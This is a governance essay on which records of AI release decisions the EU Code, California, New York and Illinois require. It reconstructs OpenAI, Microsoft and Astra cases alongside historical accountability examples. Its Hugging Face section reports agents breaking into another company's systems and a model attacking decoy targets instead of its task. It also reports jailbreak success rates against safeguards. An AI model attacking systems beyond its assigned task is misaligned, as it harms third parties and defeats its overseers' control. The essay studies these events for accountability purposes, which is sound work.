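OpenAI's justification clause closely follows the Code's wording on acceptable risk and foreseeable conditions. The justification that Google DeepMind mentions in its framework, but does not promise to write, probably also comes from the Code. A signatory has to write this justification whether or not its public framework mentions it.

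The description of how the company decided could be the most valuable part for a later reader, but the Code leaves open much of what that description should contain. A company might write that its chief executive approved the cyber model on 10 March after rejecting the safety group's advice to wait for better monitors. Or it might write only that its leadership reviewed the assessment and decided to proceed. Both sentences describe how the company decided, but a reader could reconstruct the decision only from the first.

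The Code requires the company to disclose whether input from external actors, such as governments, informed the decision, and whether and how independent evaluators informed it. Measure 7.2 has no matching rule about internal advisers. If a company overruled both an outside tester and its own safety group, it would have to disclose the tester's role but could argue that it need not mention the safety group.

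The safety margins make the written reasons easier to check. Under Measure 4.1, a margin must allow for uncertainties such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, safeguards that attackers get round, and improvements in the model after the assessment. Suppose a company would consider the cyber model too dangerous if it could break into half of a set of practice networks, and sets its limit at 30 per cent to leave a margin. A score of 35 per cent would then break the company's own rule, though it might look safe to a reader who didn't know about the margin.

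Measure 7.3 covers what the company knew, in more detail than OpenAI's list for the Safeguards Report. The company must provide all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must describe the resources it gave its testers, the limitations of its safeguards, and how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the model at its full ability. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. These samples could show whether the cyber model failed to break into a network because it lacked the skill or because it refused to try, which might not be clear from the score alone. Measure 7.4 also requires any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows.

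The main gap is that signatories don't have to give the AI Office a Model Report until they are about to put a model on the market. Before then, Measure 4.2 still allows them to continue developing or using the model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. A company that trained a model, let its staff use it for six months and then abandoned it might have made several risky decisions without ever having to write a Model Report.

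### What a signatory must keep and hand over

Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to their safety framework and to every update within five business days of confirming it (Measure 1.4). Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why (Measure 1.3). The AI Office should therefore be able to tell which rules applied on the day of a decision. This is harder for outsiders when a company revises its framework as often as Anthropic did in 2026.

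At least once a year after a model goes on the market, a signatory must also assess whether it has followed its framework. The assessment must include any times it failed to do so since the last assessment, and the reasons. For example, a company that released a model without a review its framework required would have to record that in the assessment.

The AI Office may see more than the public does. OpenAI calls its governance framework the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework for the purposes of the Code. A fuller version could contain approval rules that the summary omits.

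Measure 10.1 of the EU Code of Practice comes closest to a general duty to keep decision records. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, tests and safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they followed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. This could cover a decision to continue training that never led to a Model Report. But signatories don't have to keep this information in one place, and may compile it when the AI Office asks. An account compiled later from emails would be much more useful if it included the dated emails.

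The Code's transparency chapter covers more ordinary technical information, for which the European Commission (2025) offers a standard form. According to the law firm Freshfields, this information includes a model's training process, data and energy use, and signatories must keep it for ten years. The form is not designed to show who approved a model's release.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The public has no similar power to demand a Model Report, and EU confidentiality rules protect what companies send to the AI Office. Journalists may therefore find it almost impossible to reconstruct a well-documented decision that a regulator could reconstruct easily.

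### Signatories and other companies

When the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had said it would not sign. Companies can join later, so the investigator would need the list as it stood in May 2026.

Meta still has to comply with the AI Act. A company that has not signed the Code can demonstrate compliance in other ways, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, explains that the documentation duties in Article 53(1)(a) and (b) cover all providers of general-purpose models, with an exception in Article 53(2), and that providers of models with systemic risk have to document more. Under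 Article 55(1), these providers must also evaluate their models, document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, and document and report serious incidents.

The Act itself does not include the list in Measure 7.2, so Meta has to be able to show that it assessed and reduced the risks, but it has not promised the AI Office a description of how it decided to proceed. It might still write one, because a company that has not signed the Code must show officials that it complies by other means. Meta's promise to publish its rationale for wide releases may also give the public more information than the signatories' confidential reports do.

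### California's SB 53

California's law has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its documentation requirements apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text.

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Under paragraph (4), the framework must describe how the company approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively within the company. Under paragraph (9), it must describe how the company uses internal governance practices to ensure that staff carry out these processes. A company could arguably meet both requirements with a short account of a committee that reviews test results before each release.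 The law would not require it to identify the committee's members, keep minutes or record the committee's advice.

However, the duty to comply with the framework can turn a company's promise into a legal obligation. OpenAI has designated its governance framework as the one California requires, and in it promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable. If OpenAI failed to do so, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million under section 22757.15. It is less clear whether the duty also covers OpenAI's promise to document the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, because that promise is in the Preparedness Framework, a separate document to which the governance framework refers readers for more detail.

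This rule may discourage precise promises. A company that promised a signed approval for every model would break the law if one were missing, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate oversight". The penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a public case may matter more.

The transparency report provides evidence about individual models. Any developer covered by the law must publish one before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model (section 22757.12(c)). The report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. A large developer must add summaries of:

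- its assessments of catastrophic risk;
- the results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- other steps it took to meet its framework for that model.

A company can put all this in a system card. It must publish the summaries by the day of release, so it has to write them before it knows how the release will go. But it doesn't have to explain why it considered the remaining risk worth taking.

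If a developer redacts a published document, the law requires it to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted information for five years (section 22757.12(f)(2)). Suppose a developer's full assessment of the cyber model runs to 80 pages, and it publishes a two-page summary with one sentence blacked out. It must keep that sentence for five years, but the rule doesn't expressly require it to keep the 80 pages, because leaving material out of a summary is different from redacting it.

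Companies may keep the longer document anyway for their own protection. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith (section 22757.12(e)). A company accused of exaggerating its safeguards would want a dated report showing what its staff believed at the time.

When a large developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (section 22757.12(b)(2)). Meta's removal of its "Stop" and "Do not release" rules in April 2026 would presumably count as a material change. The justification would give Meta's reasons for replacing the rules, but not its reasons for later considering a particular model safe enough to release under the new ones. The law also does not require companies to keep old versions of their frameworks available.

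Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models (section 22757.12(d)). These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

California law also creates some records of disagreement. Section 1107.1(e) of the Labor Code requires large developers to let employees responsible for critical safety risks report concerns anonymously within the company. The process covers specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, as well as violations of the law. The company must update the employee every month and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing. A later reader might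 learn from such a report that somebody had warned against a release, though not who. An adviser who only thought the model needed another month of testing would probably not use this process, so it would not capture most ordinary dissent.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White. The amendment replaced the whole article. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers would have had to keep these records, and an unredacted copy of their safety protocol with revision dates, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits those duties, so older summaries of the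 Act may be out of date.

The final version closely follows California's law. Section 1421 requires a framework, a transparency report with the same summaries, and a published justification within 30 days of a material change. Its retention rule also covers only redacted information, which the company must keep for five years. The law contains no separate duty to keep the published text of an old framework. Other people may have saved that text, but probably only the company has the redacted parts.

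New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Under New York's wording, an investigator could more easily object to a single vague sentence about how the company reviews its assessments before a release. But a detailed description of the usual process would not show what happened in a particular case.

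New York requires a large developer, under section 1428, to file a statement that identifies its major owners and three contacts, one of whom is responsible for receiving official inquiries. That contact could be a company lawyer who had no part in any release, but would know where to send a question about who approved a release.

Section 1429 lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including requiring companies to send it their safety frameworks. If companies had to send every version, the office would have an archive that did not depend on their own record-keeping. It is less certain that the office could require signed internal approvals, because the section's examples concern what companies report or publish.

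### What an Illinois auditor may inspect

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Earlier, a draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the delay would give a young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits.

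The duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor every year both begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before its audit duty begins. Under section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has met section 10's requirements, including that it comply with its own framework. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result.

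The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. This should include internal approvals if the auditor needs them to check whether staff followed the framework. If a company has promised a written justification for every release, the auditor could ask for each one. If it has promised only that its leadership will review the evidence, the auditor would probably still want proof of the review, but the Act does not specify what proof is required.

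The audit report must describe any material deviations from section 10 and explain their rationale. Suppose a company released the cyber model before finishing a test that its framework required, because a customer needed the model urgently. The report should cover both the missing test and the reason, so the Illinois requirement could lead to written reasons for a decision that broke the rules. But an auditor would write those reasons months later, and might have only the company's explanation to rely on.

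The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its duties. This could show whether the head of safety had real authority or could only make suggestions. The auditor's report must list the people who worked on the audit and include the lead auditor's signature, but the Act doesn't require it to identify who approved each model's release.

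The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. The Act sets no comparable retention period for the internal approvals that the auditor inspected. For security reasons, the company can also prevent the auditor from copying or removing documents. If the company later deleted an approval, the auditor's description might be the only evidence that the approval had existed.

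Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Illinois otherwise follows California on transparency reports, justifications for framework changes, five-year retention of redacted information and anonymous reporting of concerns by staff.

### The six questions put to each text

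The table covers only what the texts require. A company could answer more of the questions by keeping better records than it has to.

| Question | EU Code, for signatories | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, with audits from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company know? | Yes, in detail | In summary | In summary | In summary; the auditor may see more |
| What did its advisers recommend? | Outside input; internal advice perhaps as a key decision | Not required | Not required | Only if the auditor finds it and reports it |
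| Who took the final decision? | Not by name | Not required | Not required | Not by name |
| When? | Before release; exact date not stated | No later than the release date | No later than the release date | No later than the release date |
| For what reasons? | Yes, why the risks were acceptable | Only for changes to the framework | Only for changes to the framework | For changes to the framework and material deviations |
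| Who disagreed? | Not stated | Some anonymous warnings | Not required | Some anonymous warnings |

The EU Code has the strictest requirements for evidence and reasons. If the model of May 2026 came from a signatory and was on the EU market, the investigator should ask for its Model Report first. The transparency report that California requires would be a useful second source because it is public. If its summary of the risks differed from the confidential Model Report, the investigator would want to know why.

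New York's law adds little to this comparison for a company that already follows California's. Its final text has no process for anonymous staff warnings, so it provides even less evidence of dissent than California's. The Illinois audit could add a great deal, but only if the company's framework makes specific promises about records.

### The missing name

The laws and the Code require companies to assign responsibility, but not to prove which person exercised it. Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The company can assign it to job titles, committees or legal entities. For instance, OpenAI assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited.

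A job title identifies who made a decision only if the record also gives the exact date and the person in that post had not delegated the decision. Recording names could expose staff, but this is less of a concern for an EU Model Report, which confidentiality rules already protect.

An official can still ask who made a decision. The AI Office could request the name as part of the description of how a signatory decided to proceed, and an Illinois auditor could ask to see who signed an approval. A company that recorded the name at the time could answer within minutes. Otherwise the official would have to rely on people's memories, and after a serious incident those people would have strong reasons to attribute the decision to someone else.

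## What can be reconstructed in actual cases

On 1 October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a lawyer under oath that he didn't know whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the company's safety board. He had sent OpenAI's directors a memo on the subject in 2023.

If the safety board kept files, one entry could settle the question. Outsiders have to rely on witnesses' memories, journalists' reporting and what companies choose to publish.

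The body was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an internal safety board. These are probably the same body. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not yet apply to the DSB's work, because the framework's first version dates from December 2023.

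### Three enhancements to GPT-4

In winter 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's board that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

"Winter 2022" could mean the beginning or the end of the year. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, so Altman more likely spoke to the board in late 2022 or early 2023.

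How Toner found out is more important, but it is unclear from the summary. She may have asked for the paperwork and received an approval for only one enhancement. In that case, the committee might have approved the other two in a meeting without recording it, and Altman's statement could have been true. Or a committee member may have told her that the committee had never approved the other two, which would be much stronger evidence that Altman was wrong.

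He could also have made an honest mistake. A committee might say it has no objection in principle but wants one more test, and a busy chief executive might remember this as approval. A dated list of the three enhancements, with the committee's decision beside each, would have shown the directors whether he had misreported a clear refusal or misunderstood an ambiguous answer.

This account shows that OpenAI's chief executive and one of its directors held different views about what the safety committee had advised. It leaves out what the three enhancements were, who sat on the committee, why it approved one of them, and whether OpenAI released the other two anyway.

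### GPT-4 Turbo in court

The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is better because some of it is sworn testimony from a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI who now runs a rival developer, xAI, sued them over the company's conversion to a for-profit business. OpenAI has argued that the lawsuit is mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's motives do not make the testimony false, but lawyers on both sides chose their questions to win a case about the conversion, not to establish step by step how OpenAI had approved a model.

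Before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Sutskever sent a 52-page memo to its three independent directors, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* quotes one section heading, "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Mira is Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer. Jason is Jason Kwon, who may have been its general counsel, though Sutskever could not remember what title Kwon held then.

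Murati gave her own account in video testimony the court heard in May 2026. Harrison Dupré, relying on a report by The Verge, writes that Altman had told Murati that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Harrison Dupré does not name the model, but it was probably GPT-4 Turbo, since the lawyer who questioned Sutskever about the DSB section called it "the Turbo matter".

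| Evidence | Date | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati's screenshots | Before the memo | What people wrote to each other | What they said aloud, and what other messages would show |
| Sutskever's memo | Before Altman's dismissal in November 2023 | What Sutskever believed and what the directors read | Whether his sources were right |
| Sutskever's deposition | October 2025 | How he compiled the memo | Whether the DSB reviewed the model |
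| Murati's testimony | Heard in May 2026 | What Altman told her, on her account | Kwon's exact advice, and whether the DSB reviewed the model |

The memo is a contemporaneous record of what Sutskever believed. A later reader might mistake it for a record of how OpenAI handled the model, because it is a long document from 2023, written by a senior insider with screenshots attached. But all his screenshots about the DSB came from Murati, and he never asked Kwon about the matter. He also conceded that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review, although at the time he thought he knew.

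OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, drew out these answers and had an interest in making the memo look weak, but the weaknesses are real. Sutskever did not withdraw his view of Altman and said he had learned no facts that changed it. He also said that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation", which is a good way to treat the memo's second-hand claims.

Murati's testimony is first-hand evidence of what Altman said to her. But it is one person's account, and according to Bloomberg Government she also testified that Altman had undermined her, so a careful reader would want Altman's and Kwon's accounts too. An email from Kwon setting out his advice would be better evidence than all three recollections.

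Even if Murati is right about the conversation, GPT-4 Turbo may have had a full safety review. Altman could have misdescribed the lawyers' opinion, Murati could have discovered this, and OpenAI could then have sent the model to the DSB. The model may also not have needed a review, for instance because the DSB had already examined a very similar one. Murati's testimony is about Altman's honesty, because that is what the lawyers questioning her wanted to know about. An investigator asking whether the model was safe to release would need the DSB's file.

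None of this evidence shows who approved the release of GPT-4 Turbo, when, or why. The dispute over the DSB is documented mainly because Murati took screenshots and Sutskever included them in a memo on a broader subject.

That memo was also nearly lost, because Sutskever, worried about leaks, sent it as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to end the discussions. The memo survived and became Exhibit 19 in the lawsuit. Sutskever's lawyers have a second memo, about OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An employee who wants to tell directors about a problem may thus have good reasons to put as little in writing as possible, even though later readers often need such documents most.

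### Microsoft's test in India

Some models reach the public without any published assessment. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of the joint safety committee, and Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board about the test.

The first public evidence of a test in India came from outside both companies, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out signs that Microsoft had tested its Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, there. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* dated the apparent test to the end of 2022. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* includes Microsoft's answer from February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020 and had used what it learned to develop the new Bing.

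Microsoft's statement confirms that it tested a chatbot in India, but it doesn't settle whether Microsoft tested GPT-4 there before the committee approved it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a test in late 2022 could have used it, but one in late 2020 could not. Microsoft said when its testing began but not which model people in India were using two years later. "Earlier models" could mean only older systems or also include an early version of GPT-4.

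A reader can conclude only that the timing fits the claim about GPT-4. Microsoft's statement contains nothing about the committee, and the claim that Microsoft went ahead without approval rests on a later account in a summary of Altman's dismissal.

The definition of "deployment" also matters, because a joint committee that reviewed deployments might not have had to review a limited trial in one country. Someone at Microsoft could have decided in good faith that the trial was only a test, while someone at OpenAI assumed that it needed approval because members of the public were using the model. To find out whether Microsoft broke a rule, a reader would need to know what the committee's rules were in late 2022 and who decided that they did not apply. Companies are least likely to write down a decision that a rule does not apply, because nobody thinks of it as a decision at the time.

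OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, when it announced the model, but the card can't fill the gap. OpenAI says there that it had been testing GPT-4 and improving the model and the protections around it since August 2022, and that these protections change how the model behaves. If people in India did use GPT-4 in late 2022, their version lacked several months of these improvements. When a company publishes an assessment later, it may describe a safer product than the one its first users had.

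### The release of GPT-6 Astra

By 2026 OpenAI had a public framework and published a good deal about its decisions. On 7 August it determined that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical capabilities for cyberattack. It designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began the release on 3 September. The 1 September announcement is long and fairly candid, so Astra is a good test of how much a reader can learn from a company that wants to explain its decisions.

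The reconstruction is strongest on what OpenAI knew. Its model Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it again found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

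It is less clear how these results satisfy the definition of Critical. A model can meet that threshold either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's summary is close to the first criterion but somewhat looser. It writes that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which would also be true of a model that needed occasional help. The expert tests it describes involved one browser and one operating system, but the definition refers to "many" systems. OpenAI may have had more results than it published, or it may have applied the threshold cautiously, as it has done with earlier models.

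The evidence about safeguards has a similar gap. OpenAI reports how often Astra refused cyber requests but not the rate it had set as a target, so a reader can't tell whether the model met it. When testers tried to get round the refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, a large improvement on the 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got past the refusals, which is why OpenAI adds monitoring and restricts the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers.

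In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release and wrote that it was "performing a new wave of red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. The release began two days later. The results may have arrived in time and been reassuring, or OpenAI may have regarded this round as an extra check that no decision depended on. Readers cannot tell which from the announcement, but a dated approval listing the evidence the decision-maker had would show it.

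OpenAI's framework calls for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to advise on a release like Astra, so a SAG recommendation probably exists inside the company, but OpenAI does not mention the group in the announcement. Nothing in the announcement indicates what the group recommended, who accepted the remaining risk on OpenAI's behalf, or whether anyone objected. OpenAI promised more test results in a system card at launch, but not these details.

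A reader cannot date either decision exactly, but OpenAI must have reached its view of the safeguards by 1 September and approved the release by 3 September. It did give an exact date, 28 August, for restarting the large training run that it had put on hold. It says new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but does not list them all or identify who judged that the company had met them.

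Press reports can make a date less certain. Help Net Security reported that the extra monitoring of Astra's tool use began some time after the finding of 7 August, but Constantin reports that it had been required since that day. The gap between the finding and the requirement may have lasted for days if Help Net Security is right, but a few hours at most if Constantin is. Both reports appeared in the same month and concern a single instruction, so the original message, with its timestamp, would resolve the conflict.

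Some of OpenAI's reasons for releasing Astra are on the record. It believed the safeguards were good enough, and it wanted to help defenders find and fix flaws in their own systems. It also admitted that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, a kind of drawback companies tend to leave out.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is much harder to reconstruct, because OpenAI said it needed more time to meet its safety standards but did not say which ones. The SAG may have advised against the release, or the leadership may have stopped it before the SAG finished its work.

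### The Hugging Face breach

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Someone had to authorise the test, decide how to contain it, and decide when to tell Hugging Face and the public about the breach. OpenAI has published far more about how its models behave in such tests than about any of these decisions.

To study the behaviour, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the original test and placed decoy targets around them in a simulated environment, to see whether a model would attack the decoys instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that protect public users, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI points out that these figures do not describe normal use. They may not describe the breach exactly either, since Constantin writes that the model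 that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and OpenAI does not identify it as Sol.

Still, the experiment shows an advantage that investigators have with AI agents but not with people. If the logs of an agent's actions are incomplete, a company can run the same model hundreds of times in a copy of the situation. It can't do this with the manager who approved the test. Once that person knows about the breach, no experiment can show what they would have done without knowing. Records made at the time are therefore more important for human decisions than for agents' behaviour, although companies have been quicker to record the behaviour.

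OpenAI disclosed what it has said about the human decisions only after the breach. Pachocki explained that the company left the model unmonitored because it had underestimated the model. OpenAI has also said that, judging by later testing, the safeguards it was already using for public products would have prevented the breach. Together, these statements imply that the company had adequate protection available and was not using it in the test.

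That could have happened in several ways. An engineer may have proposed the safeguards and a manager may have rejected them because they would slow the research. The company may have had a general rule that tests in a sealed environment did not need them, so nobody considered the question for this model. Or staff may have switched them off on purpose, since a test of what a model can do is less informative if another system keeps interrupting it. "We underestimated the model" is compatible with all three. In the first case, OpenAI would need to look at how managers weigh safety against speed. In the second, it would need to change the rule. In the third, it would need better containment for tests that have to run without the safeguards.

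According to Constantin, OpenAI has since changed the rule and now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This should produce better logs of what agents do, but it will not record who allowed a test to begin, which protections that person agreed to leave off, or what they expected the agents to be capable of.

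The timing of the disclosure is the least documented part of the case. OpenAI's September announcement mentions the incident and what OpenAI learned from it, but not who decided when to inform the company whose systems its agents had entered. Readers can tell from the dates of public statements how long people had to wait, but not whether OpenAI spent that time confirming the facts, repairing the damage or discussing how to present the incident.

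### A release that goes wrong after six months

In all of these cases a reader has to guess at some of what happened, so it is hard to say how much a better record would have helped. An invented case makes this easier to judge.

A developer releases an AI assistant for office work on 2 March. On 2 September, criminals use it to steal patient files from a chain of clinics. They write their requests in Portuguese, and the company's monitors, which are meant to catch such requests, work badly in that language.

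In February, engineers found that the monitors caught 96 per cent of test attacks in English and 70 per cent in Portuguese. The head of safety recommended waiting three weeks for a better monitor. One of her colleagues wanted instead to release the assistant on time with Portuguese switched off. On 27 February the chief executive approved the release in all languages. The engineers had promised the chief executive the better monitor by the end of April, and she expected hardly any Portuguese-speaking customers before the summer. In April her deputy moved the engineers to another project, and nobody finished the monitor.

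An investigator arrives in September. The test results survive whatever else the company kept, because engineers need them for their own work.

**With a full record**, the investigator needs only a morning to learn what happened. The file contains the test results, the recommendation, the colleague's objection and a signed approval with the chief executive's two reasons. The investigator can check the decision whether or not she agrees with it, because both reasons were claims about the future. She asks the sales department for its February forecast and finds that the department expected a large Brazilian customer in May. The chief executive's second reason was therefore wrong when she gave it, and she could have found out with one telephone call. Her first reason was reasonable, but it depended on a promise that nobody was following up.

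**If the company recorded an approval but no reasons**, the file contains one page with the name of the model, the date and the chief executive's signature. The investigator can see who decided and when. She also has the figure of 70 per cent from the engineers, but nothing shows that the chief executive had seen it. The chief executive says she knew about the weakness and was relying on the new monitor. This is true, but the investigator can't distinguish it from an explanation prepared afterwards with a lawyer. The head of safety says she recommended waiting, but neither she nor the company can prove it.

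With no record, the investigator can't reliably identify who approved the launch. The company deletes internal chat messages after 180 days, so the messages from 27 February disappeared on 26 August, a week before the attack. The chief executive remembers leaving the launch to her deputy, but the deputy remembers a call in which she told him to go ahead. Both may be sincere, since she could have said "fine, go ahead" about the marketing plan. The head of safety, who has left for another company, remembers giving a warning. Her former colleague also remembers a disagreement, but he thinks it was about whether to support Portuguese at all. The only dated evidence of anyone's involvement is a server log showing the account of the engineer who switched the assistant on, and he was following an instruction that no longer exists.

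| Question | Full record | Approval without reasons | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company know? | Answered, including what the chief executive saw | Test results only | Test results only |
| What did its advisers recommend? | Wait three weeks | Fails: one person's memory | Fails: memories conflict |
| Who took the final decision? | The chief executive | The chief executive | Fails: two people each point to the other |
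| When? | 27 February | 27 February | By 2 March |
| For what reasons? | A promised monitor and few expected customers | Fails: explained only after the attack | Fails |
| Who disagreed? | A colleague, who wanted to switch Portuguese off | Fails | Fails: memories conflict |

The investigator would probably also recommend a different repair in each case. With no record, she might tell the company to write down who approves its releases, which would be good advice but do nothing about monitors. With only the signed page, she would see a known weakness and an approval, and might well recommend more testing in other languages, although the company had already done that testing and it had worked. With the full record, she would find the promise of a monitor by the end of April, ask who was responsible for checking it, and look through the company's other approvals for unkept promises.

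## Whether written records improve accountability

The investigator in the clinic case had two advantages that real investigators often lack. People at the company had written down what they really thought, and she could read all of it. The argument for requiring decision records relies on both, as part of five premises:

1. A record made at the time is more reliable than memory.
2. It identifies the person who really decided.
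3. People write candidly in it.
4. Having to give reasons improves the decision.
5. Someone independent can later read the file.

Written records could improve accountability even if giving reasons did not improve decisions, because an investigator could still use the reasons to understand a bad decision. This works only if the records are candid and people other than the approver can read them. Nobody seems to have compared AI companies that had to keep such records with companies that did not, so most of the evidence comes from psychology, government and the courts.

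### What people remember

Before President Richard Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate how likely various outcomes were. After the trips, they asked the students to recall their estimates. The results, published in 1975, showed that most students overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. After an accident at an AI company, an adviser could similarly misremember a mild doubt as a clear warning.

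In 1981, Ulric Neisser compared John Dean's Senate testimony about White House meetings with Nixon's tapes of them. Dean, Nixon's lawyer, had testified in great detail before the public knew the tapes existed. He was right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it, but he attributed a series of remarks to Nixon in one meeting that Nixon had not made. Memories like Dean's could establish that a company's leaders had argued about safety, but would be poor evidence of whether the head of safety had asked for three weeks or six.

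A document written at the time of the events can also mislead. Sutskever wrote such a memo to OpenAI's directors, but all his screenshots about the safety board came from one colleague. An employee who expects an inquiry may write a note mainly to protect themselves. Still, the claims in a dated note stay the same after an accident, while a witness's account can shift as the witness talks to colleagues and lawyers. An investigator can therefore check the note's claims against test results and other people's notes.

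### Who signed and who decided

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, advised NASA not to launch at temperatures below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. They feared that cold would stop the rubber O-rings in the boosters from sealing. NASA managers disputed the evidence in a conference call. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and returned with a recommendation to launch. NASA asked for it in writing, and Joe Kilminster, a vice-president at Thiokol, signed and faxed a one-page recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next day, killing all seven people on board.

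The presidential commission that investigated the accident therefore had a signed and dated recommendation, but it still needed testimony to learn how Thiokol had reached it. Four managers had made the decision, and one had told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position at the urging of NASA managers, to accommodate a major customer. The page Kilminster signed included none of this. It listed several points under the words "engineering assessment" and did not mention that engineers still objected.

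NASA had plenty of paperwork about the danger, but its procedures also failed to get it to the people deciding whether to launch. The officials who made the final decision didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching in writing, or that its engineers still opposed the launch after their managers changed position. Two of the most senior officials didn't know that a manager had waived a formal launch restriction concerning the O-rings for six flights in a row.

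The Challenger disaster only partly supports requiring signatures. The signature showed who had taken formal responsibility for the contractor's advice, which is more than outsiders know about most AI releases. But it would have been far more useful if the contractor had also had to send the engineers' objection. Anthropic's rule that internal feedback goes to the board with the Risk Report is a sensible precaution against the same failure, although the board sees the feedback only after the two officers have approved the report.

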